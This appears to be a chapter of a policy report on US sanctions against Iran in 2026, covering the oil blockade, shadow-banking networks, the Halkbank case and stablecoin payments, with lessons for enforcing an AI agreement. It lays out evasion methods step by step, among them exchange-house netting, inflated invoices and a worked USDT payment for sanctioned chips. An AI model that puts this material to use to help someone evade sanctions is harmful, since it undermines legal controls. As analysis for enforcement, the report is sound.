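On 24 April the Treasury sanctioned Hengli's refining business, along with nearly 40 ships and their owners or managers, according to Iran Watch's *U.S. Sanctions Intensify Pressure on Iran’s Oil Trade Network in China* (2026). Hengli is much bigger than an ordinary teapot. The group employs over 300,000 people and earns more than $100 billion a year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese Hengli Group company primary importer of sanctioned Iran crude oil*. US officials and shipping brokers say Hengli has received at least five million barrels of Iranian oil from sanctioned ships since 2023. That minimum averages under 6,000 barrels a day, so either the officials have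 traced only a small part of Hengli's purchases or the company matters less to Iran than the Jerusalem Post headline suggests.

A week later the State Department sanctioned Qingdao Haiye, a terminal company it said had imported tens of millions of barrels, according to Iran Watch's *U.S. Sanctions Tighten Grip on Iran-China Oil Trade* (2026). A terminal can be a better target than a refinery because it may serve many buyers. In April the Treasury had also told banks to look closely at payments involving Shandong refineries and threatened to sanction foreign banks that supported Iran, S&P Global reported. China responded in May with its order forbidding compliance with the sanctions on Hengli and four other refiners.

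After a preliminary peace deal in June failed, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent launched Operation Economic Outcast on 24 August. He said every country would get a deadline to end the Iranian business that US officials had identified there. He also demanded the closure of all foreign branches of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank. The United States also sanctioned nearly 90 people, companies and ships, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Escalation Targets Third Countries Supporting Iran Trade* (2026). A week later, Debevoise noted that the campaign had produced few new sanctions despite its strong language.

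The August list left out China's large banks. *China warns of retaliation against Washington's Iran sanctions* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that a month before President Xi was due in Washington, Beijing warned it would retaliate against any major expansion of the sanctions on Chinese companies. A large Chinese bank has good reason to fear losing its dollar accounts, but it can also see how much closing them would hurt the United States. If it thinks Washington will not accept that harm, p is close to zero however large D is. Sanctions experts interviewed in Raufoglu's *What If China Doesn't Play Ball?* thought the new campaign could work only if Washington acted on its threats.

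Smaller and friendlier states conceded more, as the UAE did over Banque Misr's branches. But the UAE still let some of Iran's trade through. More than a third of the Iranian cargoes that got past the blockade unloaded there, according to Kpler ship-tracking data cited by Hindustan Times.

### Telling the blockade from the sanctions

Iran's crude exports had nearly stopped by the end of 2026, but Operation Economic Outcast does not deserve most of the credit. The blockade began in mid-April, ended in early summer and resumed on 13 July, six weeks before Bessent announced the operation. In 2025, under sanctions alone, Iran had sold $48 billion of oil.

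Prices also point to the blockade. Liu and Chen (2026) reported in *Iranian oil offers to Chinese buyers fall as US blockade bites* that offers of Iranian crude fell and prices jumped in the week before the new campaign. If Chinese buyers had mainly feared sanctions, Iran would probably have had to offer bigger discounts. The price rise suggests that they still wanted the oil but less was available.

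Chinese import figures were slower to show the change. In late August, Kpler estimated that China had received about 1.2 million barrels a day from Iran so far in 2026, only slightly less than a year earlier. The same week, *China's Iranian oil imports nearly halve since war* (Gnana, 2026) described a much steeper fall. Kpler's average includes the months before the war and cargoes that had left Iran before the blockade. Kpler also warned that large amounts of oil were sitting in ships and tanks near China, which made recent imports hard to count.

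That stored oil is a rough test of sanctions on their own, because it was already past the US Navy. In November, 140 Iran-linked tankers outside the Gulf were broadcasting their positions, and 115 of them were empty, according to MarineLink's *Visible Crude Loadings Halt, Iran’s Empty Tankers Remain Idle Since September* (2026). Many of these ships had stored oil waiting for delivery, so someone evidently took the cargoes despite the sanctions on Hengli and the August campaign. The figures leave out ships that had switched off their transmitters, so they can't show that all the stored oil was sold.

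Inside the Gulf, the ships that were still transmitting showed no sign of loading crude after 17 September. Satellite images of Kharg Island, Iran's main oil port, showed no hidden tankers at the terminals between then and 1 November, though a ship could have loaded between satellite passes. Over 180 cargoes of other products, such as cooking gas and fuel oil, left Iran during the blockade. Together they were worth about $1 billion, less than Iran's crude sales brought in every two weeks in 2025.

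The US military says it has stopped Iran from exporting more than $33 billion of oil. At the 2025 rate, Iran would have earned about $27 billion during the months of the blockade. Higher wartime prices might explain the difference.

The behaviour of Chinese private refiners is the best evidence that the blockade stopped purchases of Iranian oil that sanctions could not. Once Iranian cargoes stopped arriving, the refiners switched to Iraqi crude at $11 to $13 a barrel above the international benchmark, according to Bloomberg's *China refiners turn to Iraqi oil*. They had been able to replace Iranian oil all along, but sanctions had never made it risky enough for them to give up the cheaper supply.

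### The deadlock over relief

Neither the sanctions nor the blockade had produced a nuclear agreement by early December 2026. The two sides came close in June, when they signed a memorandum that promised Iran an eventual end to all sanctions, access to its trapped money and a $300 billion reconstruction fund. The United States suspended oil sanctions on 22 June after Vice President Vance said Iran would readmit UN nuclear inspectors, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US temporarily suspends Iran oil sanctions as nuclear inspectors return*.

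The suspension lasted 15 days. Iran resumed firing on ships in the Strait of Hormuz in late June, amid disputes over the trapped money and other terms, and OFAC withdrew the oil licence on 7 July. In November Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, asked what the point of an agreement was if it might be broken two months later, according to enikos.gr's *Ιράν* (2026).

The talks then stalled over who should move first. Iran wanted the United States to lift the blockade, release its money and allow oil sales before serious negotiations began, according to Khaleej Times' *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026). Washington wanted both sides to act at the same time and Iran to make nuclear commitments that inspectors could check from the start. In September an official had said Trump was willing to ease sanctions in return for nuclear progress, according to The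 Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump willing to bend on Iran sanctions*. On 20 November Trump said Iran wanted a deal but not one he could accept, according to JNS's *Trump wants ‘real deal’ with Tehran that is ‘acceptable to me’* (2026). On 1 December Qatar was still trying to restart negotiations, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

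A US official told Reuters that the economic pressure was "devastating Iran". A European official said the military campaign had strengthened Iranian hardliners and made the nuclear problem worse. Both could be right, since a government can become poorer and less willing to compromise at the same time. Iran has refused to let inspectors back in during the war, so outsiders know less about its uranium than they did before.

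US law makes it hard to promise lasting sanctions relief. The president can waive most of the sanctions, but a later president can stop renewing the waivers. The president can end the main banking sanctions law only by certifying that Iran no longer supports terrorism and has dismantled its ballistic missiles and any nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, so nuclear concessions alone are not enough. Congress also has the right to review a nuclear agreement with Iran, and the administration's claim that this right did not cover the June memorandum gave another reason to doubt that relief would last.

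Private banks can also undo sanctions relief. In 2023 the Biden administration agreed to move $6 billion of Iranian oil money from South Korea to Qatar as part of a prisoner exchange. Several banks declined to take part despite US assurances. Less than a month after the transfer, Hamas attacked Israel, and US and Qatari officials agreed not to let Iran use the money for the time being. It apparently remains in Qatar.

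### Why the campaigns ended differently

In 2018 the United States showed that it could drive away most of Iran's trading partners without a coalition, provided they needed dollars. Many accounts credit the 2013 deal to the coalition of that time, when UN resolutions had condemned Iran's programme, Europe had given up its oil, and Russia and China took part in the negotiations. That coalition probably mattered more for the politics than for the economic pressure. In 2013 no major power was telling Iran that the United States was in the wrong, but in 2018 even Britain, France and Germany said so.

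The United States also demanded much more in 2018, including an end to all enrichment, new limits on missiles and a withdrawal of Iranian forces from Syria. Iran had agreed to limit only its nuclear programme in return for specific sanctions relief, and it might have refused these wider demands even under equally strong European pressure.

Iran was unusually vulnerable in both cases because it relied on oil for most of its foreign currency, and most of that oil left one island in large ships. But its income after 2019 depended heavily on what China would tolerate. China cut its purchases by about a quarter between 2011 and the interim deal, when it was helping to negotiate with Iran. It later let its private refiners replace most of the customers Iran had lost elsewhere. The threat to close dollar accounts was no weaker, but it no longer reached the firms buying the oil.

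The promise of relief seems to explain Iran's choices better than the amount of pressure does. Iran made its largest concessions when it expected something in return, and the 2026 blockade has cut its oil income more than any earlier measure without producing a deal. This conclusion is tentative because there are so few cases, and especially because the war gave Iran new reasons to want a nuclear deterrent.

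### Applying this to an AI violator

A state or firm that breaks an AI agreement may have no export like oil. Iran's oil and gas revenue fell by $55 billion in 2012, roughly a tenth of its economy. A proportional loss would cost China nearly $2 trillion a year. No US government is likely to impose that loss over a training run, because American companies and consumers would bear much of the damage.

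A private laboratory with foreign customers is a better fit. Suppose it earns $500 million a year selling access to its models abroad. A government coalition could let customers keep using the existing models but require their banks to hold the payments in escrow. Inspectors could then approve the release of about $40 million for each month the laboratory kept its chips under monitoring. The laboratory would have a steady reason to cooperate, and it could see that the money existed. The scheme would have little effect, though, if the laboratory's own government was willing to replace the $500 million.

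Gradual cuts would work less well for computing power than they did for oil. Each barrel Iran couldn't sell reduced its income, but a laboratory that loses 18 percent of its chips can still finish the same training run by taking about 22 percent longer, so a four-month run would take a little under five months. An exception that gave cloud providers 180 days to make their first cut would let the run finish. Providers would have to cut off the laboratory within days, so governments would need to arrange replacement customers or compensation in advance.

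The teapot refineries also have a likely counterpart in small data-centre operators that earn nothing abroad. These operators could charge a violator more than the market price, just as the refiners demanded a discount from Iran. Naming them one by one would probably achieve as little as naming refineries did. Focusing on the firms that supply them with advanced chips might work better, because those firms are fewer and depend more on dollars.

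Sanctions and inspections would also have to support each other. In Iran's case, inspectors could count centrifuges and weigh uranium, so negotiators could tie each payment to a verifiable step. If a government expelled inspectors from an AI laboratory once sanctions began, nobody could verify the steps needed to lift them. An AI agreement could reduce that risk by releasing the first funds once inspectors returned, even if disputes over the rest of the programme remained unsettled.

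## Front companies, exchange houses and disguised trade

Most of Iran's large banks have been under US sanctions for years, but in 2025 the country collected money for its oil and paid for imports. It relied on exchange houses, which change currency and send money for customers, and on companies abroad that exist mainly to hold bank accounts. A state or firm under blocking sanctions for breaking an AI agreement would probably want the same kind of help, and might hire some of the same people.

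### How an exchange house settles debts across a border

Suppose a tyre importer in Tehran owes a supplier in Dubai 5 million dirhams. In the same week, a trader in Dubai owes 4 million dirhams to a copper exporter in Isfahan. An exchange house with an office in Tehran and a company in Dubai can settle both debts:

1. The importer gives the Tehran office rials worth 5 million dirhams.
2. The Dubai trader pays 4 million dirhams to the exchange house's Dubai company.
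3. The Dubai company adds 1 million dirhams of its own and pays the tyre supplier.
4. The Tehran office pays the copper exporter rials worth 4 million dirhams.

Leaving out fees, the exchange house has settled 9 million dirhams of debt without sending any money across the border. It is 1 million dirhams short in Dubai and holds extra rials of the same value in Tehran. A later customer with a debt in the other direction may correct the imbalance, or the exchange house can move the 1 million. Banks in Dubai see only payments between local companies.

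This is called netting, an ordinary practice. CHIPS does much the same for banks in New York, and many migrant workers send money home this way. It becomes sanctions evasion when it serves a customer the law forbids others to pay.

Iran also matches debts on a national scale. In November 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned the Iran Center for Exchange of Currency and Gold, which connects exporters who have earned foreign currency with importers who need it. The Treasury says the centre facilitates tens of billions of dollars of trade a year, according to Israel National News' *Trump administration targets Iran's financial lifeline with new sanctions*.

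Netting works best when debts in the same place and currency roughly balance, and Iran's often don't. Its oil customers pay mostly in yuan, while its armed forces and their partners abroad need other currencies. Exchange houses therefore also convert the oil money, according to The Zambian Observer's *US sanctions Iranian exchange houses involved in oil revenue transfers*. Any transfers they make through banks leave records.

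### The rahbar companies

Many sanctioned Iranian banks leave their foreign payments to a private management firm called a rahbar (Persian for "leader"). According to the US Treasury's *Economic Fury Targets Iran Shadow Banking Facilitators*, these firms run thousands of shell companies (legal entities with little or no real business) that have accounts at foreign banks.

The Treasury describes one such chain, in which Shahr Bank's rahbar, Farab Soroush Afagh Qeshm, works through HMS Trading, a Dubai company that arranges payments for Iranian oil. HMS used companies in other countries, including Shuqun, a British company that transferred more than $70 million for Iran's state oil company. A bank that looked up Shuqun would have found a Filipino owner and no obvious link to Iran.

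Much of the work of disguising payments is clerical. A team in the United Arab Emirates prepared documents for Chinese shell companies, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Dismantles Iranian Regime’s Global Clandestine Currency Networks* (2026). A Dubai firm called Alps International made invoices on the letterhead of whichever shell was to receive the money, so the paperwork would match if a bank asked what a payment was for.

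On 28 April 2026 OFAC sanctioned 35 people and companies in these networks. They included the rahbars of six more banks, among them Bank Sepah, which finances Iran's missile programme. On 23 November it added more than two dozen others, including Bank Sarmayeh's rahbar, two exchange houses and ten companies in Dubai, Turkey and Hong Kong. The Treasury says one of the Dubai companies, Recaz Star, transferred more than $170 million.

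Sanctioning the rahbar directors who manage the shell companies makes sense, because they can replace a shell quickly and cheaply. But most of them live in Iran and probably keep little money where the United States could freeze it. The sanctions hurt them mainly if foreign banks close the shells' accounts, and those banks usually know only the shells' names. A list of directors is therefore less useful to a bank in Dubai than the names of the companies that hold accounts there.

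### FinCEN's analysis of $9 billion in payments

The best public data on these networks comes from FinCEN's *Iranian Shadow Banking* (2025). FinCEN collected reports from US financial institutions about payments made in 2024, kept those of $500,000 or more, and removed any whose link to Iran it could not corroborate. That left 2,027 transactions worth about $9 billion, an average of $4.4 million. All the money passed through correspondent accounts in the United States.

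| Type of company | Money sent or received | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Likely shell companies | $5 billion | 56% |
| Oil companies with possible links to Iran | $4 billion | 44% |
| Shipping companies | $707 million | 8% |
| Investment companies | $665 million | 7% |
| Possible technology buyers | $413 million | 5% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because a payment from an oil company to a shell counts in both rows.

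The largest flow ran from China to Dubai. Companies that were likely shells sent $4.2 billion, and 89 percent of that came from accounts that Hong Kong companies held at banks in China. Most of it went to other likely shells in the UAE. This fits Iran's need to move oil money from the country where it earns it to a place where it can spend it.

Of the companies with links to Iran, 166 accounted for 95 percent of the activity. Even with so few targets, the networks may be hard to disrupt. OFAC had acted against Iran's shadow banking eight times in 2026 by early August. FinCEN still found in November that the networks' methods had changed little that year, according to Minfin's *$14,7 млрд через тіньові фінансові мережі* (2026).

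The $9 billion could overstate or understate Iran's dollar business. Banks report suspicions, so some payments may have been lawful, and some reports cover attempts that failed. If $10 million went from an oil buyer to a shell company and then to a second one, FinCEN could count it as $20 million. But the total leaves out smaller payments, payments in yuan or cryptocurrency, and anything that no bank noticed.

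FinCEN's second analysis identified $14.7 billion between January 2025 and August 2026. It drew on 4,983 suspicious-activity reports, according to L'Identità's *Assedio finanziario all'Iran*. The largest flows into the UAE came from banks in China ($2.6 billion), Singapore ($981 million) and Britain ($922 million), according to JNS's *US government sanctions more than two dozen people, entities aiding Iran's 'shadow*.

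The new total averages about $735 million a month, compared with $750 million in 2024. FinCEN thinks the real flow may have fallen. It had asked banks in June 2025 to look harder for these networks, so they may have reported a larger share of the payments, which would keep the averages close.

### False invoices

Invoices give a network another way to move money. Suppose a front company in Dubai wants to send $300,000 to an associate in Hong Kong. It buys 1,000 water pumps from the associate at an inflated price:

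| | True sale | Invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Price of each | $200 | $500 |
| Total | $200,000 | $500,000 |

In this example of trade-based laundering, the Dubai company pays $500,000 for pumps worth $200,000, so the extra $300,000 reaches Hong Kong in what looks like an ordinary sale. The seller could get the same result by invoicing for 2,500 pumps at the true price and shipping only 1,000. Underpricing the goods moves value the other way, because the buyer can resell them for more than it paid.

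Traders can also lie about what the goods are or where they come from. They have mixed Iranian oil with other countries' oil and relabelled it with forged documents, often as "Malaysian blend", according to Baker McKenzie's *FinCEN Issues Alert on IRGC Money Laundering Through Front Companies*. Kurdistan24's *US Treasury Sanctions Global Network Smuggling Hundreds of Millions in Iranian Gas* reports that others sold Iranian gas in Asia as Omani gas. Buyers in such cases may believe the papers.

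### Halkbank and the gold trader

The best-documented case of disguised trade involves Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank. US prosecutors alleged that it secretly moved $20 billion of restricted Iranian money, turned oil revenue into gold and cash, and used documents for food shipments that never took place. Food served as a cover because the sanctions allowed Iran to spend its trapped oil money on food.

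Reza Zarrab, a Turkish-Iranian gold trader, was at the centre of the scheme. Turkish police arrested him in 2013 in a corruption investigation, but he was soon free, and the government purged many of the investigating officers. US authorities arrested him in Miami in 2016, when he arrived for a family holiday.

Zarrab pleaded guilty in October 2017 and testified in New York against Mehmet Hakan Atilla, a Halkbank executive. He said he had paid millions of dollars in bribes to Turkish officials, and that Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, then prime minister, had approved two banks' part in sham gold trades in 2012. Erdoğan called the allegations an American plot to blackmail Turkey, according to WTOP News' *Gold trader gets time served in Iran sanctions case that strained US-Turkey* (2026). The jury convicted Atilla, who maintained his innocence, and the judge sentenced him to 32 months in prison.

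Prosecutors charged Halkbank itself in 2019. The bank pleaded not guilty and argued that it was immune from prosecution as a state-owned company. US courts spent years on that question until the Supreme Court let the case go ahead in October 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Turkey's Halkbank, U.S. Justice Department agree to resolve criminal charges, judge says*.

Halkbank never went to trial. The Justice Department reached a deal with the bank in March 2026, and a judge dismissed the charges on 17 June. Cyprus Mail's *Judge dismisses US criminal indictment of Turkey's Halkbank* (2026) reports that the bank paid nothing and admitted no crime. The bank agreed to avoid transactions that benefit Iran and to let a monitor review its controls. In July the same judge sentenced Zarrab to the 22 months he had already spent in jail.

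BNP Paribas paid almost $9 billion for moving less than half as much money as prosecutors said Halkbank moved. The Justice Department attributed the Halkbank deal to Turkey's help in securing a ceasefire between Israel and Hamas, according to The Straits Times' *Key witness in US probe of Turkey's Halkbank avoids prison time*. A bank whose government is useful to Washington could reasonably conclude that its risk is lower than the BNP Paribas case suggested.

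The people who worked on the scheme fared worse than the bank. Some received prison terms, and Zarrab's lawyers say Turkey seized $172 million of his assets because he cooperated. Someone asked to run payments for a state or firm that broke an AI agreement might fear prison or the loss of their own assets more than a fine on their employer.

### How investigators trace a network

Investigations often start with suspicious-activity reports. A US bank has to report odd-looking payments to FinCEN, which can compare them with reports from other banks. The reports miss netting and any payment that stays inside a foreign bank. They can also arrive late, since FinCEN's data on 2024 included reports filed as late as July 2025. In November 2026 an intrusion led FinCEN to take some systems offline, and it gave some institutions until 30 December to file overdue reports, according to Eurasia Review's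 *Money Moves Faster Than The Warning*.

Company records can link a suspicious firm to others. FinCEN looked for new companies with little internet presence, large payments without a clear purpose, and addresses or trading partners shared with sanctioned firms. OFAC named two more British companies because Shuqun's owner also owned them.

Thousands of lawful companies may share the address of the agent that registered them, so a shared address alone is weak evidence that a company is a front. Directors can also hide where they come from. The Treasury says two men in the exchange-house business used citizenship of Dominica and of Saint Kitts and Nevis to hide their Iranian ties when they set up companies and opened accounts.

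Trade statistics can help investigators detect false invoices. If China records importing far more oil from Malaysia than Malaysia could have produced, some of it must have come from somewhere else. Investigators can also compare an invoice with normal prices, which would expose the $500 pumps. Price comparisons work badly for goods without a standard price, and national statistics don't identify the company responsible. Two countries' figures may also differ for innocent reasons, such as freight costs or goods that arrive the following year.

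Once investigators have a name, US law lets them subpoena account records, even from a foreign bank if it has a correspondent account in the United States. In 2019 an appeals court upheld contempt orders against three Chinese banks that had refused to provide records in a North Korean case. A small bank with no US account has much less reason to comply. Even a bank that cooperates can hand over only what its customer gave it, which may be a false invoice.

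Informants can explain what the records leave out, as Zarrab did. Legal 500 reports that FinCEN offers them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties the government collects. A data-centre engineer or a shipping clerk might notice an illicit AI project before any bank did. But informants who expect a reward or a shorter sentence have a reason to exaggerate.

### What evasion costs

This secrecy costs Iran money through modest losses that add up, as an example with guessed rates shows. A cargo of one million barrels might have a market value of $70 million. A discount of $10 a barrel leaves $60 million. If the intermediaries take 6 percent, $56.4 million is left, and a three-month wait for payment at 12 percent annual interest reduces its value to about $54.7 million. If one payment in twenty never arrives, the seller can expect about $52 million, roughly a quarter less than the oil was worth.

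Theft may be a serious cost of relying on intermediaries. In August 2026 the Treasury said Iran was losing substantial sums to corruption and mismanagement in its shadow banking system. *‘Iran’s Leaders Are Panicking’* (Klein 2026) reports that in November the Treasury sanctioned oil intermediaries that it accused of keeping billions of dollars from earlier sales. Iran can't easily sue them, because a lawsuit would expose the trade. But the Treasury benefits if Iran's exporters distrust their intermediaries, so its claims need independent support.

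Sanctions can partly succeed despite evasion if their purpose is to leave a government with less to spend. Losing a quarter of the value of every cargo would reduce Iran's revenue year after year. But some of that money stays with well-connected Iranians, who have reason to want the sanctions to continue. The government may also cut spending on ordinary people before it cuts the missile programme.

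If evasion raised the price of the $3 billion AI cluster in the earlier example by 25%, the violator would need another $750 million, enough to stop a start-up but perhaps not a large state. The same mark-up on 240 chips would be less than $2 million, which would hardly deter anyone already willing to break the agreement.

### Hiding oil sales and hiding chip purchases

An oil exporter has to keep selling for years, so investigators who find its network of front companies late can still disrupt the next sale. A laboratory may need to buy its hardware only once, so a report that reaches FinCEN six months after the purchase could come too late.

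A small purchase is much easier to hide than a large one. The 240 chips would cost less than two average payments in FinCEN's 2024 data. The $3 billion cluster would cost about 680, more than all the possible technology buyers FinCEN found that year would spend in seven years at the same rate. Those buyers are the closest match to an AI violator, and they received 87 percent of their money from likely shell companies, mostly in Hong Kong. Nearly half of the total went to firms in Oman. The buyers' small share of the dataset could mean that Iran bought little technology in dollars, or that banks are bad at recognising such purchases.

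Using an existing evasion network would save the violator time. The Treasury says a Shahr Bank employee worked with VTB, a sanctioned Russian bank, on currency conversions, so these networks do help one another. But US officials may already be watching them, so a new company with no history of evasion could be safer for a single purchase.

Chips are harder to hide than oil once they arrive. A refinery can blend Iranian crude with other oil, and the fuel is burned within weeks. Servers have serial numbers, come from a few manufacturers, and need power and repairs for as long as they run. A false customs label might get them into a country, as prosecutors allege in some chip-diversion cases, but the data centre will still use just as much electricity. The payments for a small cluster, however, are easier to hide than the payments for years of oil sales.

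## Cryptocurrency and stablecoins

Front companies need bank accounts, which banks can close. Cryptocurrency lets two people exchange value without a bank. Many computers keep a shared record of who holds what, called a blockchain, and the owner of a balance moves it by signing an instruction with a secret key. Cryptocurrency weakens US control because no bank in New York checks the names of the sender and recipient before the money moves.

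Cryptocurrency can also extend US control. Sanctioned parties mostly use stablecoins, which are digital tokens that a company promises to redeem at a fixed price, usually one US dollar. The company can often freeze the tokens at any address. If two traders in Dubai settle a bill in dollar stablecoins, a single request from Washington to the issuer may be enough to stop the payment, whereas Washington has no way to stop the payment itself if they use dirhams. The ledger is also public, so investigators can follow the tokens without a subpoena.

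### Bitcoin, dollar tokens and a rouble token

Bitcoin has no issuer, so there is no company that OFAC can order to freeze coins. The US government can take someone's bitcoin only by obtaining the private key or by ordering an exchange that holds the coins to hand them over. Iran can also acquire new bitcoin by mining, in which computers compete for coins that the network pays out. This turns cheap electricity into something Iran can sell abroad. But bitcoin's price can move by 10% in a week, and most suppliers quote prices in ordinary money, so the holder usually has to find somewhere to sell the coins.

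Dollar stablecoins avoid the price swings. They made up more than 99 percent of the value of all stablecoins in July 2025, according to FinCEN and OFAC's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026). The largest is USDT, issued by Tether, a company based in El Salvador. About $183 billion of it was in circulation in October 2026, according to CoinGape's *Tether CEO Claims Wallet Freezes Cut Iran-Linked Stablecoin Volumes by 94%* (2026).

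Tether keeps much of its reserves in US government debt, and the New York firm Cantor Fitzgerald is one of its custodians. Under the earlier decision rule, Tether therefore resembles the large bank. If its $183 billion in reserves earns 4 percent a year, Tether makes about $7.3 billion. The reserves behind $550 million of Iranian tokens would earn $22 million, and Tether keeps earning that after freezing the tokens, at least until a court orders it to pay the money out. Tether therefore loses very little by cooperating, unless frequent freezes drive away other customers.

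A stablecoin can also be out of Washington's reach altogether. The main example is A7A5, a token worth one rouble. A company in Kyrgyzstan issues it, and the roubles behind it are on deposit at Promsvyazbank, a Russian state bank that has been under US sanctions since 2022. OFAC can put the issuer on its list, but it can't make the issuer freeze anything. The issuer could even help a sanctioned customer by cancelling tokens at an address OFAC had listed and issuing new ones at a fresh address.

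### Paying for 240 chips in USDT

Suppose a laboratory under blocking sanctions wants to buy the 240 chips from the earlier example, for $7.5 million, from a reseller in Dubai.

1. A front company gives renminbi to a broker in Hong Kong, who sends 7.5 million USDT to the front company's wallet (an address on the blockchain and the key that controls it).
2. The front company signs an instruction to send the tokens to the reseller's wallet.
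3. A validator, one of the computers that add new entries to the ledger, records the transfer. On Tron, a blockchain that many USDT users prefer because it is cheap, this takes about a minute.
4. The reseller sends the tokens to an exchange in Dubai and sells them for dirhams.
5. The exchange's bank pays the dirhams into the reseller's account.

| Who could stop it | How | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
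| Broker or exchange | Refuses the customer or holds the tokens | Some brokers don't ask who the customer is |
| Issuer | Freezes either wallet | Has to learn the address while the tokens are still there |
| Validator | Leaves the transfer out of the ledger | Another validator can include it |
| Bank that cashes out | Refuses to pay the exchange or the reseller | The reseller can keep the tokens and spend them |

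Validators are the least promising place to apply pressure. If a share r of them refuse to process a transfer, it waits an average of 1/(1 − r) blocks, which are the batches of transactions added to the ledger. On Ethereum, another large blockchain, a new block appears every 12 seconds, so even if 90 percent of validators refused, the average wait would be two minutes. To keep the transfer out permanently, a large majority would also have to reject any block that contained it. In 2022, OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service on Ethereum that mixes users' coins to hide where they came from. Late that year, more than half of new blocks passed through intermediaries that screened out Tornado Cash transactions, but the transactions still went through after a short delay.

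The issuer's power is much stronger, but the issuer usually acts after a payment has gone through. A New York bank checks a payment before releasing it, whereas Tether may freeze USDT after it has moved. By then the laboratory may have its chips, and the reseller is left holding the frozen tokens. This risk should make resellers more careful, but a determined buyer would pay them to take it. A reseller who saw a 5 percent chance of a freeze before he could cash out would want about 5.3 percent more for the chips, or some $400,000.

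The payment may also avoid the legal theory OFAC used against the tobacco company in Mumbai, because no US bank handles it. The Senate Banking Committee's *National Security Advisory* warns of a loophole that could let people outside the United States pay sanctioned parties in stablecoins and escape enforcement. Secondary sanctions don't need a US link, so OFAC could still sanction the broker, the exchange or the reseller.

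### Garantex and its successor

The Russian exchange Garantex stayed open for almost three years after OFAC sanctioned it in April 2022. It processed at least $96 billion in cryptocurrency from April 2019, according to US prosecutors, and its customers included ransomware gangs. Prosecutors say it moved its working wallets to new addresses every day so that exchanges checking for its old addresses would miss it.

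In March 2025 US, German and Finnish authorities seized Garantex's website and servers, Tether froze wallets holding about $28 million, and Garantex closed. But its managers had prepared a replacement called Grinex, registered in Kyrgyzstan. The US Treasury says customers recovered their frozen balances through Grinex in a token called A7A5. OFAC sanctioned Grinex and the token's issuer that August.

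A7A5 reduces the risk that Tether will freeze a user's funds, as it did with Garantex. A Russian importer can hold its money in A7A5, which Tether doesn't control, and swap it for USDT only when it needs to pay a supplier in China. The money may be in USDT for minutes instead of weeks. But the importer still depends on someone willing to sell it dollar tokens, and those sellers have more to lose. The European Union banned dealings in A7A5 in late 2025, and FinCEN proposed restrictions on the A7 payment network in October 2026. Both measures put pressure on these sellers.

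### Iran's purchases of USDT

Iran's central bank has used USDT to defend the rial. A central bank normally defends its currency by selling dollars from its reserves, but much of Iran's money is trapped in foreign banks. The bank therefore bought more than $500 million of USDT in April and May 2025, according to leaked documents and research by the analytics firm Elliptic described in Bloomberg's *Iran Turns to Crypto Assets to Offset Rial Crisis, Report Says* (2026). Until June 2025, most of the tokens went to an Iranian exchange, where users could hold or trade them. Elliptic put the total at $507 million and called it a lower bound, according to Protos' *Iran’s central bank stacked $507M USDT last year, report* (2026).

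In June 2026 OFAC sanctioned Iran's largest exchange, Nobitex, along with several of its leaders and three other exchanges. Orrick (2026) reports that OFAC alleged Nobitex had helped Iran's central bank obtain hundreds of millions of dollars in stablecoins and had moved regime assets abroad after the war began. On 7 August OFAC listed another Iranian exchange, Aban Tether, which had handled millions of dollars of transactions involving exchanges already under sanctions, according to the U.S. Treasury.

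Iranians also use foreign exchanges. In January 2026 the Treasury sanctioned two exchanges registered in Britain, Zedcex and Zedxion. The analytics firm TRM Labs attributed to the exchanges' network about $1 billion in stablecoin flows linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to American Banker's *What Iran's Hormuz toll and romance scams have in common* (2026). In a February letter, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) alleged that nearly $2 billion had reached sanctioned parties through Binance, the world's largest exchange, before anyone detected it. Binance has disputed the allegations. It has good reason to take the threat of US penalties seriously, because in 2023 it pleaded guilty to earlier US charges that included sanctions violations and agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion.

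In August 2026 OFAC's *Determination Pursuant to Section 1(a)(i) of Executive Order 13902* (2026) exposed Iran's digital-asset sector to secondary sanctions. An exchange in Tehran clearly falls within that sector, but it is unclear whether a Turkish company that repairs Iranian mining machines does. Miller & Chevalier point out that OFAC could already treat Iranian exchanges as financial institutions and had sanctioned several on that basis. The determination therefore matters more as a warning to foreign brokers, and to the banks that cash out for them, than as a new power over exchanges in Iran.

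### Does freezing work?

In April 2026, Tether froze $344 million of Iranian tokens in two wallets, according to crypto.news' *US freezes $344M in crypto tied to Iran* (2026). In July it froze another $131 million in four wallets linked to Iran's central bank. Those four had received more than $165 million, so about a fifth of the money had already left, according to COINTURK's *ABD, İran Merkez Bankası bağlantılı 4 cüzdanı yaptırım listesine aldı*. Iran still owns the frozen tokens, which remain visible at those addresses, but it can't move or redeem them. The US government would need to take a further legal step to seize them permanently.

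In September 2026, Democratic investigators in the Senate published an analysis of 846 wallets that governments had sanctioned or blocked over links to Iran. They found that 84 percent dealt only or almost only in Tether's USDT, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *US senator seeks probes into Tether over Iran wallets* (2026). They accused Tether of repeatedly failing to freeze wallets and of ignoring others with publicly known ties to Iran or terrorist groups, according to The Block's *Tether’s USDT at center of Iran’s shadow banking network* (2026). They also asked whether the company's ties to the Trump administration had earned it lenient treatment. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used to run Cantor Fitzgerald, and his sons now lead it.

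The 84 percent figure covers only wallets that governments had already caught, so it can't show how much of Iran's crypto trade uses USDT. Governments may catch more USDT wallets partly because USDT has an issuer they can ask to freeze funds.

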